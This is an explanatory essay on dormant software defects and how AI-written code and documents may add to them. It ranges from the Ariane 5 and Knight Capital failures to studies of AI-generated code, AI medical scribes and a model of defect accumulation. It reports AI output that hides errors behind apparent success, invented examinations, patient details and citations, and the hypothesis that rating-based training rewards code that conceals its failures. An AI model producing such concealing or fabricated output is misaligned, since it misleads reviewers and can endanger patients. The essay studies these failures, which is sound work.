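The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded less than a minute after liftoff on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was software that had worked well on the previous model, Ariane 4.

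Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 both carried units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer. Part of the units' software aligned their sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, the alignment continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

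The alignment software calculates a number related to horizontal velocity and converts it to a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767, the same limit as in the warehouse example. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in this kind of conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the unit's computer. They reasoned that those three could never become large enough to cause an error.

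They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The unit then shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

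The requirement was more than ten years old, but the latent condition was probably younger. Like the Paris backup, the code became unsafe only when the project adopted it for Ariane 5, which had a different trajectory. An ordinary flight then triggered the defect, and the launcher was lost. The Board does not give the launcher's price.

The Board found no direct explanation in the source code for leaving three variables unprotected, and the unit's specification did not state the resulting limits. This missing documentation was itself a latent condition from the start, because someone who knew the limits could have compared them with Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

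### Knight Capital: disused code and one missed server

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

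The old code, called Power Peg, sent small orders to fill a customer's larger one and stopped when a counter showed that the larger order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had activated it, but nothing did for seven years.

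In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if the new code had replaced the old code on all eight servers, but a technician copied it to only seven, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

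Several defences could have limited the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and its staff generally did not read them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

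The defect was seven years old, counting from the change to the counter, and an incomplete update triggered it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, on top of its trading loss (SEC, 2013).

Knight had a warning of sorts the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Reason would have called its response tokenism, because Knight guarded against that particular mistake without asking more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders.

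### Six kinds of trigger

These cases contain six kinds of trigger: rare timing, load, unusual input, changed use, an incomplete update, and recovery from an earlier failure. Some overlap, as when DynamoDB's recovery also produced a heavy load. The list is probably incomplete because it comes from accidents serious enough for an official report. AWS, for example, promises a public summary only after outages with a broad and significant impact. The list therefore can't show how common each kind is among the smaller failures that companies never describe publicly.

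An ordinary test runs a program on inputs someone chose and compares the result with what that person expected. Such a test can miss each kind of trigger for a different reason.

Defects that depend on rare timing may not show up in testing. Howard thought a test of the code behind the DynamoDB outage might run a million times without producing the sequence that caused it. Even if the test failed once, an engineer might run it again, see it pass and put the failure down to a glitch. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* adds that people are bad at judging how probable "extremely rare" combinations of events are in very large systems. If one request in a billion goes wrong, a million test runs have about one chance in a thousand of showing the fault. According to Howard, Amazon's shops recently sent DynamoDB 151 million requests a second on Prime Day, its annual sale. At that rate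 the fault would occur about nine times a minute.

Heavy load is hard to reproduce in testing because test systems are usually smaller than the live one, and few companies could afford a full copy. In December 2021, an automatic expansion of one AWS service caused a surge of connections that overwhelmed part of the company's network. AWS's programs were supposed to wait longer between attempts, and AWS had tested this behaviour, but a latent issue prevented them from waiting long enough. AWS (2021) reported that the code had been in use "for many years".

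How long a disturbance lasts can matter as much as its size. Cognito, an AWS service that handles logins, could store data locally while another service, Kinesis, was briefly unavailable. AWS later explained that a prolonged Kinesis problem triggered a latent bug in the storage code, which stalled Cognito's servers. A test that interrupted Kinesis for only a minute would probably not have triggered the bug.

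Unusual input is hard to test for because the same person often writes both the program and its tests. A developer who handles failed responses but forgets invalid ones, as happened at the Support Center, is likely to leave the same gap in the tests. Unusual input also triggered the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world.

Testers work from a specification, so they can miss a change in use that the specification leaves out. The partners in the Ariane 5 project had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the specification for the measuring unit, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight could also have revealed the error, but in 1992 the project decided to use a simulated unit in them, partly because it considered the real one fully tested already. After the accident, engineers ran the software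 with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

Developers also tend to test finished versions of a program, whereas an incomplete update produces a mixture of versions. Knight's new code worked correctly on all seven servers that had it, so testing that code more thoroughly would not have helped. If each of eight servers can have either the old code or the new, there are 256 possible arrangements, and 254 are mixtures.

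Recovery gets less testing than normal operation because most tests start from a healthy system. AWS had tested its server launches at large scale, but it began building tests of how the launch system recovers only after the October outage. Recovery can also hide the original fault. In an earlier outage of AWS's storage service, the surge of recovery activity made it hard for engineers to find the cause, which AWS eventually identified as a memory leak.

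### Rehearsing the triggers

Engineers can produce a trigger on purpose instead of waiting for one, a practice called fault injection. They shut down a component, slow it down or cut its connection, and see whether the rest of the system copes. In large systems of many connected computers, this is called chaos engineering, which AWS describes as injecting failure "in a controlled manner". Netflix does this in the live system that its customers use. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes its platform, which automatically designs and runs experiments with failures and slowdowns. Working on the live system largely removes the problem of scale, because the traffic is real.

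Fault injection might well have exposed the DynamoDB defect. The new plans and the clean-up were routine that night, and engineers could have deliberately caused the only unusual event, the delay to one Enactor. They would probably have needed many attempts, because the delay had to last until that Enactor's plan was old enough for the clean-up to delete, and had to end at almost exactly the wrong moment.

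A rehearsal can also leave out the part that later breaks. Howard said that his team had more or less practised for the DNS system being unable to make progress. But the team's recovery tools were designed on the assumption that the Enactors would be working, so many were useless when the Enactors failed.

The more fundamental limit is the number of combinations. Engineers can test 100 possible disturbances one at a time in 100 experiments, but some defects appear only when two or three disturbances coincide. One hundred disturbances form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At one experiment an hour, day and night, the single disturbances would take about four days, the pairs nearly seven months and the triples more than 18 years. By then the system would have changed many times, and most of the results would be out of date. If the order of the disturbances also matters, each triple needs six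 experiments, and varying how long each disturbance lasts would add more.

*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, by Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, describes how Netflix's engineers dealt with having too many combinations of failures to test them all. The paper's method starts from a successful request and works backwards to find which failures could have prevented the success, so that engineers can skip combinations that could not make a difference.

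*Monkeys in Lab Coats*, by Alvaro and Andrus, describes using the method on the process that starts up the Netflix app. The process involved about 100 services, so if each one can either work or fail, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations. The team ran 200 experiments and found six critical bugs. This is good evidence that a well-chosen sample can find serious defects, but it doesn't indicate how many remained. The DynamoDB defect also depended on the timing and order of events, which Alvaro and Andrus listed as future work.

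Mathematical models are better suited to finding timing problems. An engineer describes a system in a formal language such as TLA+, and a program then searches the possible sequences of events in the model for one that breaks a stated rule. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe TLA+ as central to how the company checks its critical services. AWS had no such model of DynamoDB's DNS system before the outage. Surfing Complexity notes that a model made at the design stage would not have caught the defect, because the design was correct at that point.

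To catch it, engineers would have had to compare the code with the model again as the code changed. Howard's team did this after the outage using Amazon Q, which found the differences that had caused the defect. Some of the other differences it reported were deliberate simplifications in the model, so the engineers still had to work out which ones mattered.

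## How AI work produces errors that stay hidden

People wrote the software that failed on Ariane 5 and at Knight Capital, so dormant defects existed long before AI systems wrote code. AI output could still contain more of them, or contain kinds that are harder to find. Four mechanisms might have that effect:

- Code can suppress an error and carry on as if nothing had happened.
- A change can make sense locally but break a rule stated elsewhere in the system.
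- The reasons behind a choice can disappear, so that later maintainers cannot tell when its assumptions expire.
- Polished output can lack the usual signs of doubt, so that reviewers don't know where to look.

All four also occur in human work. Whether AI makes them more frequent is harder to establish, and most of the evidence concerns code.

### Code that suppresses errors

Suppose a chemical plant's control software runs this function before it lets more gas into a tank:

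```
function safe_to_fill(tank):
    try:
        pressure = read_sensor(tank)
        return pressure < LIMIT
    on any error:
        write_to_log("sensor read failed")
        return true
```

Suppose an AI writes a function that uses a pressure sensor to check whether a tank is safe to fill. The function gives the right answer while the sensor works. If the sensor stops responding, the function adds a line to a log and returns "true", the same value it returns when the tank is safe. The rest of the program receives the same value in both cases, so this latent defect causes it to open the valve when the pressure is unknown.

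If the last line returned "false", a broken sensor would stop the filling, and somebody would soon investigate. The choice of default decides whether the fault stays hidden. Carrying on after an error isn't always wrong, though. An online shop that cannot load a customer's recommendations can reasonably show its bestsellers instead.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in software that runs AI agents, describes a real case in which 67 checks could not fail. The software stored the code for these checks in a field with the wrong name, so it ran empty code for each one, which produced no error, and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until someone deliberately broke what a new check was supposed to protect and the check still passed. The case shows how long such a failure can last, but not that AI-written code is especially prone to it.

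Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that it is. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their output. A program that crashes gets a bad rating, but one that returns a wrong answer may get a decent one if the rater doesn't notice. Training could therefore push models towards code that hides its failures. To test for this, Parris built a scanner called AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit) with 15 checks, two of which need a human reviewer. One of the 15 looks for code that reports success after a critical step has failed, as the tank function does.

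In the main comparison, published in April 2026, Parris took 955 files from changes that AI agents made to public software projects. He compared them with 955 files that showed no sign of AI involvement, matched by programming language and size. The table gives the number of high-severity findings (patterns that clearly conceal a failure) per file.

| Language | Files in each group | AI files | Human files | Ratio |
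|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 327 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 311 | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 317 | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All | 955 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

The largest gap was in error handling, where the AI files failed 263 times and the human files 185 times. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, with 96 failures to 80, and several other checks were about equal. Parris takes this as a sign that the scanner has no general tendency to flag AI code more often, which seems fair.

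The study has several weaknesses. Parris is its only author, his own lab makes the scanner, and he designed the checks after noticing the pattern in AI-assisted projects. The scanner flags suspicious patterns, some of which programmers may have intended, and the paper does not report how many were real defects. The matching also did not account for each program's purpose, so the agents may have worked on programs that need more error handling.

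The averages may also depend on a few bad files. In an earlier pilot with 300 files in each group, the overall ratio was only 1.32 and Python showed almost no difference. One file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human TypeScript code, enough to reverse the result for that language. The larger study gives no margin of error for its ratio of 1.80, and it cannot show that training on human ratings is the cause. Parris acknowledges that showing this would require comparing models before and after such training.

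A much larger study partly points the other way. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions (small units of a program) written by people in Python, Java and C with versions written by models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, which were given each function's description and opening line. Automatic analysers checked all the code. In Java, catching every kind of error was one of the five most common faults in the human code, with about 10,000 cases, but it was not in the top five for any model. In Python, the analyser found 13,157 failures to check properly for unusual conditions in the human code, 8,214 in Qwen's, 1,539 in OpenAI's and 528 in DeepSeek's, though it gave most of the human ones its lowest severity rating.

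One possible reason is that the models' functions were only about half as long. Improta and colleagues think the models often left out error handling, which would leave less of it to get wrong. In Python, an unhandled error normally stops the program, so people notice it. But in C, a function often reports failure only through its return value, and a program that ignores this value carries on. DeepSeek's C code ignored such values in about 17,000 places, more than twice as many as the human code.

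Suppressed errors are therefore common in human code too. AIRA provides some evidence that they are more common in AI code, but it is a single study by an author with a stake in the result. The difference also seems to vary with the model and the programming language.

### Defects in AI and human code

The comparison by Improta and colleagues has the advantage that people and models wrote code for the same tasks. The table shows the share of functions in which an analyser found at least one defect, then the share with at least one security problem.

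| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55% / 5.6% | 39% / 8.0% | 61% / 8.0% | 62% / 5.7% |
| Java | 34% / 3.0% | 35% / 8.2% | 70% / 19.6% | 27% / 6.1% |
| C | 46% / 8.9% | 42% / 9.4% | 49% / 9.1% | 46% / 6.7% |

On ordinary defects, the human code usually fell between the best and the worst model. On security, every model did worse than the human code in Python and Java. Severe security problems were also more common in the models' Java code. The human code had 889, Qwen's had 1,409 and DeepSeek's had almost eleven times as many as the human code. But in C, the human code had the largest number of severe problems, at 13,565, while the models' code had between 5,941 and 11,491.

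The kinds of defect matter more here than the totals. Human C code had many more buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Code from all three models had more race conditions in which a program checks something and then acts after the result has gone out of date. DeepSeek's code had 6,593 of these, compared with 3,089 in the human code. The stale check behind the DynamoDB outage was a fault of this type.

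The models also wrote many functions that accept an input and never use it. In Python this happened about 27,000 times in the human code and 213,000 times in Qwen's. Often this is harmless. But if a developer passes a ten-second time limit to such a function, the function ignores it without an error message, and the developer may not find out until something hangs.

These figures count an analyser's warnings, which are not proven defects, and nearly half the human total in Python came from one practice that programmers often choose deliberately. The models wrote each function without seeing the program around it. Most of the models are also old, and the OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found defects in about two thirds of its answers. But they picked these tasks from a set on which the earlier models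 did badly, so the result doesn't show how often the newer model errs in ordinary work.

Evidence from real projects is more favourable to AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) examined files in which a person had fixed a bug and checked whether an AI agent had made the previous change. A ratio of 1 would mean that agents caused bugs in proportion to their share of all changes. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. Developers undid Claude Code's changes less often than human changes (1.1% against 1.6%), but they undid OpenHands' changes more often (1.38% against 1.03%).

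This counts against the view that AI code is simply worse, but like Google's count of rollbacks, it covers only bugs that somebody noticed. The method also leaves out bugs that agents fixed. That could be a serious gap, since 55% of Claude Code's changes mentioned fixing bugs in their descriptions, compared with 42% of human changes in the same projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab that found developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it when they do. Fewer modifications could mean that the code is good or that nobody has looked at it closely.

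Agents may also get easier work, which any fair comparison has to take into account. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers use them mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks such as documentation, testing and keeping software libraries up to date.

The balance between problems added and problems fixed also differs by type. According to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), AI-authored changes removed slightly more "code smells", or signs of poor structure, than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more correctness and security problems than they fixed. A programmer who judged these changes by how tidy they looked could easily miss the problems they added.

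### Changes that break a rule elsewhere

Suppose a company must erase a customer's personal data on request. Its deletion program works through a file that lists every place the company stores such data. A developer asks an AI agent to speed up a slow page, and the agent makes the page keep its own copy of customers' addresses. The page loads faster and all the tests pass, but nobody adds the new copy to the list. When a customer later asks the company to erase their data, the deletion program reports success but leaves the address in the page's copy.

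The agent's change made sense for the page but was wrong for the company as a whole. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, a review of earlier research, explains why AI might be prone to this kind of error. A model works from the text it is given, which may not include a rule that applies to the whole system. Alenezi attributes the problem to accepting code because it seems to work, without checking it against a written specification, rather than to AI assistance itself.

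Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, measured something close to this by looking for potential breaking changes, such as renaming a function that other programs may call, in 60,324 changes to individual Python files. Two reviewers checked a sample of the changes flagged by the study's tool and confirmed about 95%. The table shows the share of file changes with at least one potential break.

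| Task | AI agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better overall but worse at refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and chores (routine upkeep). They also did worse at performance work, although Ferdous and colleagues group that with the tasks at which agents are safer. This pattern fits Alenezi's explanation, because reorganising old code requires knowing what depends on it, while a new feature usually has little depending on it yet.

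A potential break is only a rough substitute for a latent defect. The tool didn't check whether any other program used the altered part, and many real breaks cause an obvious failure the first time the program runs. A break stays hidden only if the dependent code rarely runs, as with the disused code at Knight Capital. People make this mistake too. In the figures from Ferdous and colleagues, AI makes it 1.5 to 2 times as often as people do in refactoring and chores, but less often in new features and bug fixes.

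### Choices without reasons

An AI system might write a program for a water company that discards any flow reading above 400 litres a second as a sensor fault. The limit would be correct at first, because the largest pipe in the network cannot carry more than that, but the code does not record this reason. If the company installed a bigger pipe four years later, the program would begin to discard true readings on the days with the heaviest flow. An engineer who knew the reason for the limit would have raised it when the new pipe was installed.

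*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) reports that models often write fixed values or assumptions about one platform into code instead of using a general solution. In one case, the human fix was more general, using a standard tool to find the right folder on any operating system. The study catalogues failed repairs, so it doesn't show how often this happens in code that works.

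People also leave out their reasons. The source code for Ariane 5, for example, didn't explain why three variables were left unprotected. But colleagues can often ask a human author, at least for a few years. An AI system may keep no memory of the task, and if a maintainer later asks it why a limit was set at 400, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice. Alenezi lists not recording the reasoning behind generated code as a cause of technical debt.

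On the other hand, an AI system can quickly write a sentence explaining every fixed value, which few human programmers would have the patience to do. These explanations would help only if they were accurate and stated when the assumption behind the value stops holding. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend a similar practice for AI systems themselves, in which a written argument for the system's reliability lists the conditions it depends on and the changes that require new evidence.

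Unrecorded reasons are an old problem that AI may make worse by removing the person who remembers them. Neither Alenezi nor the study of failed repairs measures how often reasons go unrecorded in human work, so a higher rate with AI is plausible but not established.

### Polished output

Reviewers cannot check everything equally carefully, so they look for signs of trouble. A junior engineer who is unsure of a figure may put a question mark beside it or leave the space blank, but an AI system often writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained apparent AI errors, including references to works that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a court. An invented reference has an author, a title and a date like any other, so a reader can discover the problem only by looking for the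 work.

Something similar may happen in code. Improta and colleagues measured how predictable the structure of each function was. In human code, less predictable functions had slightly more defects, so unusual structure was a weak warning sign. In the Python code from DeepSeek and Qwen, the most predictable functions had more defects, so a reviewer who relied on that sign would have checked the wrong functions. But these correlations are small (none above 0.2 in size), and many of the defects involved were minor, such as unused inputs.

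Ferdous and colleagues describe a "Confidence Trap" in which agents' changes break things despite high confidence scores. Their evidence is thin. Almost all the scores were 8, 9 or 10, and the corresponding rates of potential breaks were 3.94%, 3.96% and 3.16%. The paper does not explain where the scores came from. If they reflect the agents' confidence, they are nearly useless for deciding which changes to review.

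People can also write confidently about things they don't know, but AI probably changes this mechanism more than the others, because a person's uncertainty tends to show somewhere in a draft and a model can remove the signs of it, even when a person wrote the draft. The evidence from code is indirect, but medical records offer a better test because researchers can compare a finished note with what people said.

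### Errors in AI-drafted clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then checks and signs. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real doctors seeing actors who played patients, and the researchers wrote 40 others.

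An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors in these notes and rated 5,898 of them important. Two AI models then tried to refute each important one, with instructions to reject any claim they could reasonably dispute, and a third broke ties. The 618 findings that survived affected 31.3% of the notes. A doctor who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12.

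The failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that never took place. Two of the three products described examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, yet the note still included an examination section describing the rash. A later reader will treat that section as a record of what a doctor saw.

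None of the scribes had access to a patient's record, which real installations often provide. A record would have prevented the invented identities and dates, and excluding those errors lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. That share also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence but lenient instructions, it confirmed 79.0% of proposed errors, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard.

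This makes studies hard to compare. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues, in which 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If errors fell independently and a note had 20 sentences, about 26% of notes would contain invented content, which is much closer to the figure of one note in three.

Estimates of omissions are particularly sensitive to the method. Omissions made up 23.1% of the failures that Fox and colleagues confirmed, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites three audits by human reviewers in which they made up between 54% and 86.3%. The same paper reports that AI judges do little better than chance at spotting what a note leaves out, so the 23.1% figure may be an undercount. Estimates of the share of notes with omissions are closer, at 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% in a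 pilot in which doctors evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes.

Doctors' own notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues describe two comparisons. In one, 30 raters who did not know who had written each note scored eleven AI products below human note-takers on every aspect of quality, though the test used only five standard cases. In the other, which a scribe company published about its own product, reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes for the same consultations. Both suggest that these errors are more frequent with AI. But as Fox and colleagues point out, the 20% figure for doctors may reflect the standard the reviewers used as much as the notes themselves.

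### From an omitted allergy to a later prescription

An omission can be more dangerous than an invention because it leaves nothing on the page to question. A constructed example shows how one might spread:

1. During an appointment about her knee, a patient mentions that penicillin once made her face swell. The scribe drafts an accurate account of the knee and leaves out the remark.
2. The doctor reads the draft and signs it. Every sentence in it is true.
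3. The practice updates its allergy list from signed notes, so nobody adds penicillin to the list.
4. A year later, the practice refers her to a hospital. Its software fills in the referral letter from the record and writes "no known allergies".
5. She arrives at the hospital with pneumonia, too confused to answer questions, and a doctor prescribes a penicillin. The prescribing software compares the drug with her allergy list and finds no conflict.

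The missing remark is the latent defect, and a serious infection in a patient who cannot speak for herself is the trigger. The prescribing software is a defence, and it works as designed, but on an incomplete list. The referral letter makes matters worse by stating "no known allergies", which suggests that somebody has already asked. A nurse who saw a blank space instead might ask about allergies.

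A doctor who writes the note could forget the same remark, but that doctor has to recall the conversation to write anything, whereas a doctor who checks a fluent draft has to notice that something is missing. Most omitted allergies probably never hurt anyone, because there are many later chances to catch the omission. A pharmacist may have an older record, a relative may know about the reaction, and hospital staff normally ask patients who are able to answer.

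The audits measured only the first of these five steps. Fox and colleagues used no real patients, so their study could not have found an injury, and the doctors in the pilot assessed their notes without tracking what later happened to the patients. The 31.3% failure rate therefore measures errors in notes under one standard. To turn it into a rate of harm, researchers would have to follow real patients whose notes lack an allergy and find out how often somebody corrects the record in time to prevent harm.

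### Procedures and hazard analyses

Written procedures can pass on old errors in much the same way. In a hypothetical example from Pan and colleagues, an AI assistant retrieves an old version of a maintenance procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. The outdated wiki page in Amazon's account of its March outage is a similar, real case. If someone then pastes the old instruction into a plant's manual, the instruction also loses any date or version number that might have shown it was outdated.

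Hazard analyses are a more serious case because engineers use them to decide which defences to build. In one common method, failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part of a system can fail, the causes of each failure, how to detect it and how to prevent it or limit the damage. An AI system drafting this list for an emergency pump might include leaks, blockages and motor faults but omit a valve that can stick after months without use. Nobody would then schedule a test of the valve, and it could stay stuck for years before a flood came and the pump failed.

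As with the allergy, every line in the analysis is correct. Human teams also miss hazards, and an AI system might suggest some that a team had overlooked. Whether using AI leads a team to miss more hazards or fewer may depend on how the team uses the draft. Engineers who write their own list first and then compare it with the AI's can benefit from both lists, but engineers who start from a complete-looking draft may only check the lines already there.

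Pan and colleagues propose using failure mode and effects analysis on AI systems, which is different from testing how well AI systems carry out such analyses. Such a test could give the same design to teams with and without AI help and compare the failures they list with those engineers already know about. The results would be harder to interpret than those of an audit of clinical notes. A reviewer can compare a note with a recording of the consultation, but no complete list of hazards exists for any real system. Sometimes people learn that a hazard was missing from their list only when it causes an accident.

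## Whether dormant errors are added faster than they are removed

A hazard that everyone overlooks can stay off a company's list of known hazards for decades while the company keeps producing new documents and code. Dormant errors build up during that time if people and AI systems add them faster than anyone removes them.

### The stock of defects

A simple equation describes the balance:

dN/dt = a − rN

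Here N is the number of latent defects in a system, a is the number added per year, and r is the yearly removal rate. If r is 0.5, defects disappear at a rate of half the current stock per year. A defect disappears when someone repairs it or when someone deletes or rewrites the code that contains it.

While the stock is small, few defects are removed and it grows. Removals increase with the stock until they match additions, which happens when N = a/r. The stock therefore settles at a level that depends on both rates, even with a steady supply of new defects.

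Suppose a company adds 1,000 defects a year and has a removal rate of 0.5. Its stock of defects settles at 2,000. It then starts using AI to write much more code and adds 3,000 defects a year. Its reviewers have more to read and know the code less well, so the removal rate falls to 0.25. The stock then settles at 12,000, six times the old level. These numbers are invented, and AI could also reduce the number of defects added or raise the removal rate.

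The number of possible pairs of defects rises even more, from about 2 million to about 72 million, or 36-fold. This is not a 36-fold increase in accidents, because most pairs are harmless and the rest cause an accident only if their triggers coincide. If an accident needs only one defect and a trigger, the relevant increase is the sixfold rise in defects, though the new defects may be rarer or less harmful than the old ones.

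The stock of dormant defects also takes years to reach its new level. It would be about 4,200 after one year, 9,100 after five and 11,200 after ten. If a company reviewed its use of AI after the first year, little more than a fifth of the eventual increase would have happened, and the company might not notice any of the added defects because they are dormant.

The equation assumes that removals rise with the stock, which may be too optimistic. If the company's engineers can repair only 1,000 defects a year, however many there are, and the company adds 3,000, the stock grows by 2,000 every year. Real companies are probably between these two cases, because defects are easier to find when there are more of them, but each repair still takes somebody's time.

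### Why use leaves the rare defects behind

The equation also applies one removal rate to every defect, although some defects are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has one defect that one test in ten would trigger and another that one in a million would trigger. After 1,000 random tests, the first defect has almost certainly been found, but the second has a 99.9% chance of still being hidden.

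A defect that affects a proportion E of tests stays hidden through t random tests with probability e^(−Et). Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, used this formula to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly. The chance of failure from a single defect falls exponentially with testing. But a large program has many defects with very different rates, and Brady and colleagues calculated that their combined effect makes the chance that the next test fails about k/t, where k is a constant for that program. Halving the failure rate therefore requires doubling the total amount of testing.

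The number of remaining defects falls even more slowly, by about k times the natural logarithm of t. For example, suppose k is 100 and the program started with 2,000 defects. Going from 10,000 tests to 100,000 cuts the failure rate tenfold, from one test in 100 to one in 1,000. But it removes only about 230 defects, so most of them may still be there.

Brady and colleagues call this a version of Murphy's law, because testing removes the fewest defects needed for the program to pass its tests. The remaining defects may be harmless until people use the program differently. The proof assumes that the tests are random and that developers correctly repair every defect they find. It also assumes that the kinds of test stay the same, which is often untrue when software gets a new user. The three researchers had seen in their own work that when one team finished testing a program and passed it to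 another tester, that tester often found important defects quite quickly.

A good safety record is therefore an even weaker guide to the number of dormant defects than Reason's model of moving holes suggests. The record measures how often defects cause trouble under current conditions, and that rate can fall greatly while the number of defects in a program that rarely cause trouble hardly changes.

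### Adams's study of IBM software

The best-known data on rare defects come from a study Edward Adams published in IBM's research journal in 1984. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for defects that had not yet caused them problems. A fix takes work to install and can introduce a new defect.

*Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) describes Adams's study and reproduces its main results. Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. He treated failures as random events and gave each defect its own failure rate. The table shows the averages for the nine products.

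| Average time between failures for one user | Share of fixes | Share of failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups account for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent groups account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. Although the products were quite different, the rarest group made up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the fixes in each.

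A rate of one failure in 5,000 years of running can be observed only across many customers, since 10,000 installations together accumulate that much running time in six months. The data include only defects that somebody found and fixed, not those that no customer had yet triggered, so the true share of very rare defects was probably higher. Adams also studied mainframe software that people wrote more than forty years ago, and code from AI systems may follow a different distribution.

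Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes early came from a small number of frequent defects, which customers found soon after a product's release. Once code had been in use for some hundreds of months in total, he thought a typical customer would do better to install the fix for most defects only after the defect had caused a problem.

Cobb and Mills recommended choosing tests at random according to how customers are expected to use the program, because such tests find the frequent failures first. They calculated that this would lengthen the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through the code. They were promoting a development method built around such tests, but their argument is sound if the aim is to reduce the failures customers see. It is less convincing as a way to find latent defects, because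 by their figures coverage testing would spend 61.6% of its effort on the two rarest groups, and they considered that effort wasted.

How much a rare defect matters depends on how many copies of the program are running. Suppose a program has 1,000 defects, and each is activated on average once in 5,000 years on any one installation. A single installation would then average one activation every five years. Across 10,000 installations there would be 2,000 a year, or one about every four and a half hours.

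If all 10,000 customers use the same product, each defect is triggered about twice a year somewhere. The supplier could hear about most of the defects within a year, and each fix would protect every customer. But suppose AI makes programming so cheap that every customer has its own version written, with 1,000 different defects in each. Defects would still be triggered 2,000 times a year in total, but each repair would help only one customer, who would otherwise have waited about 5,000 years for the same defect to cause trouble again. Repairing defects after they caused failures would therefore prevent almost no later failures.

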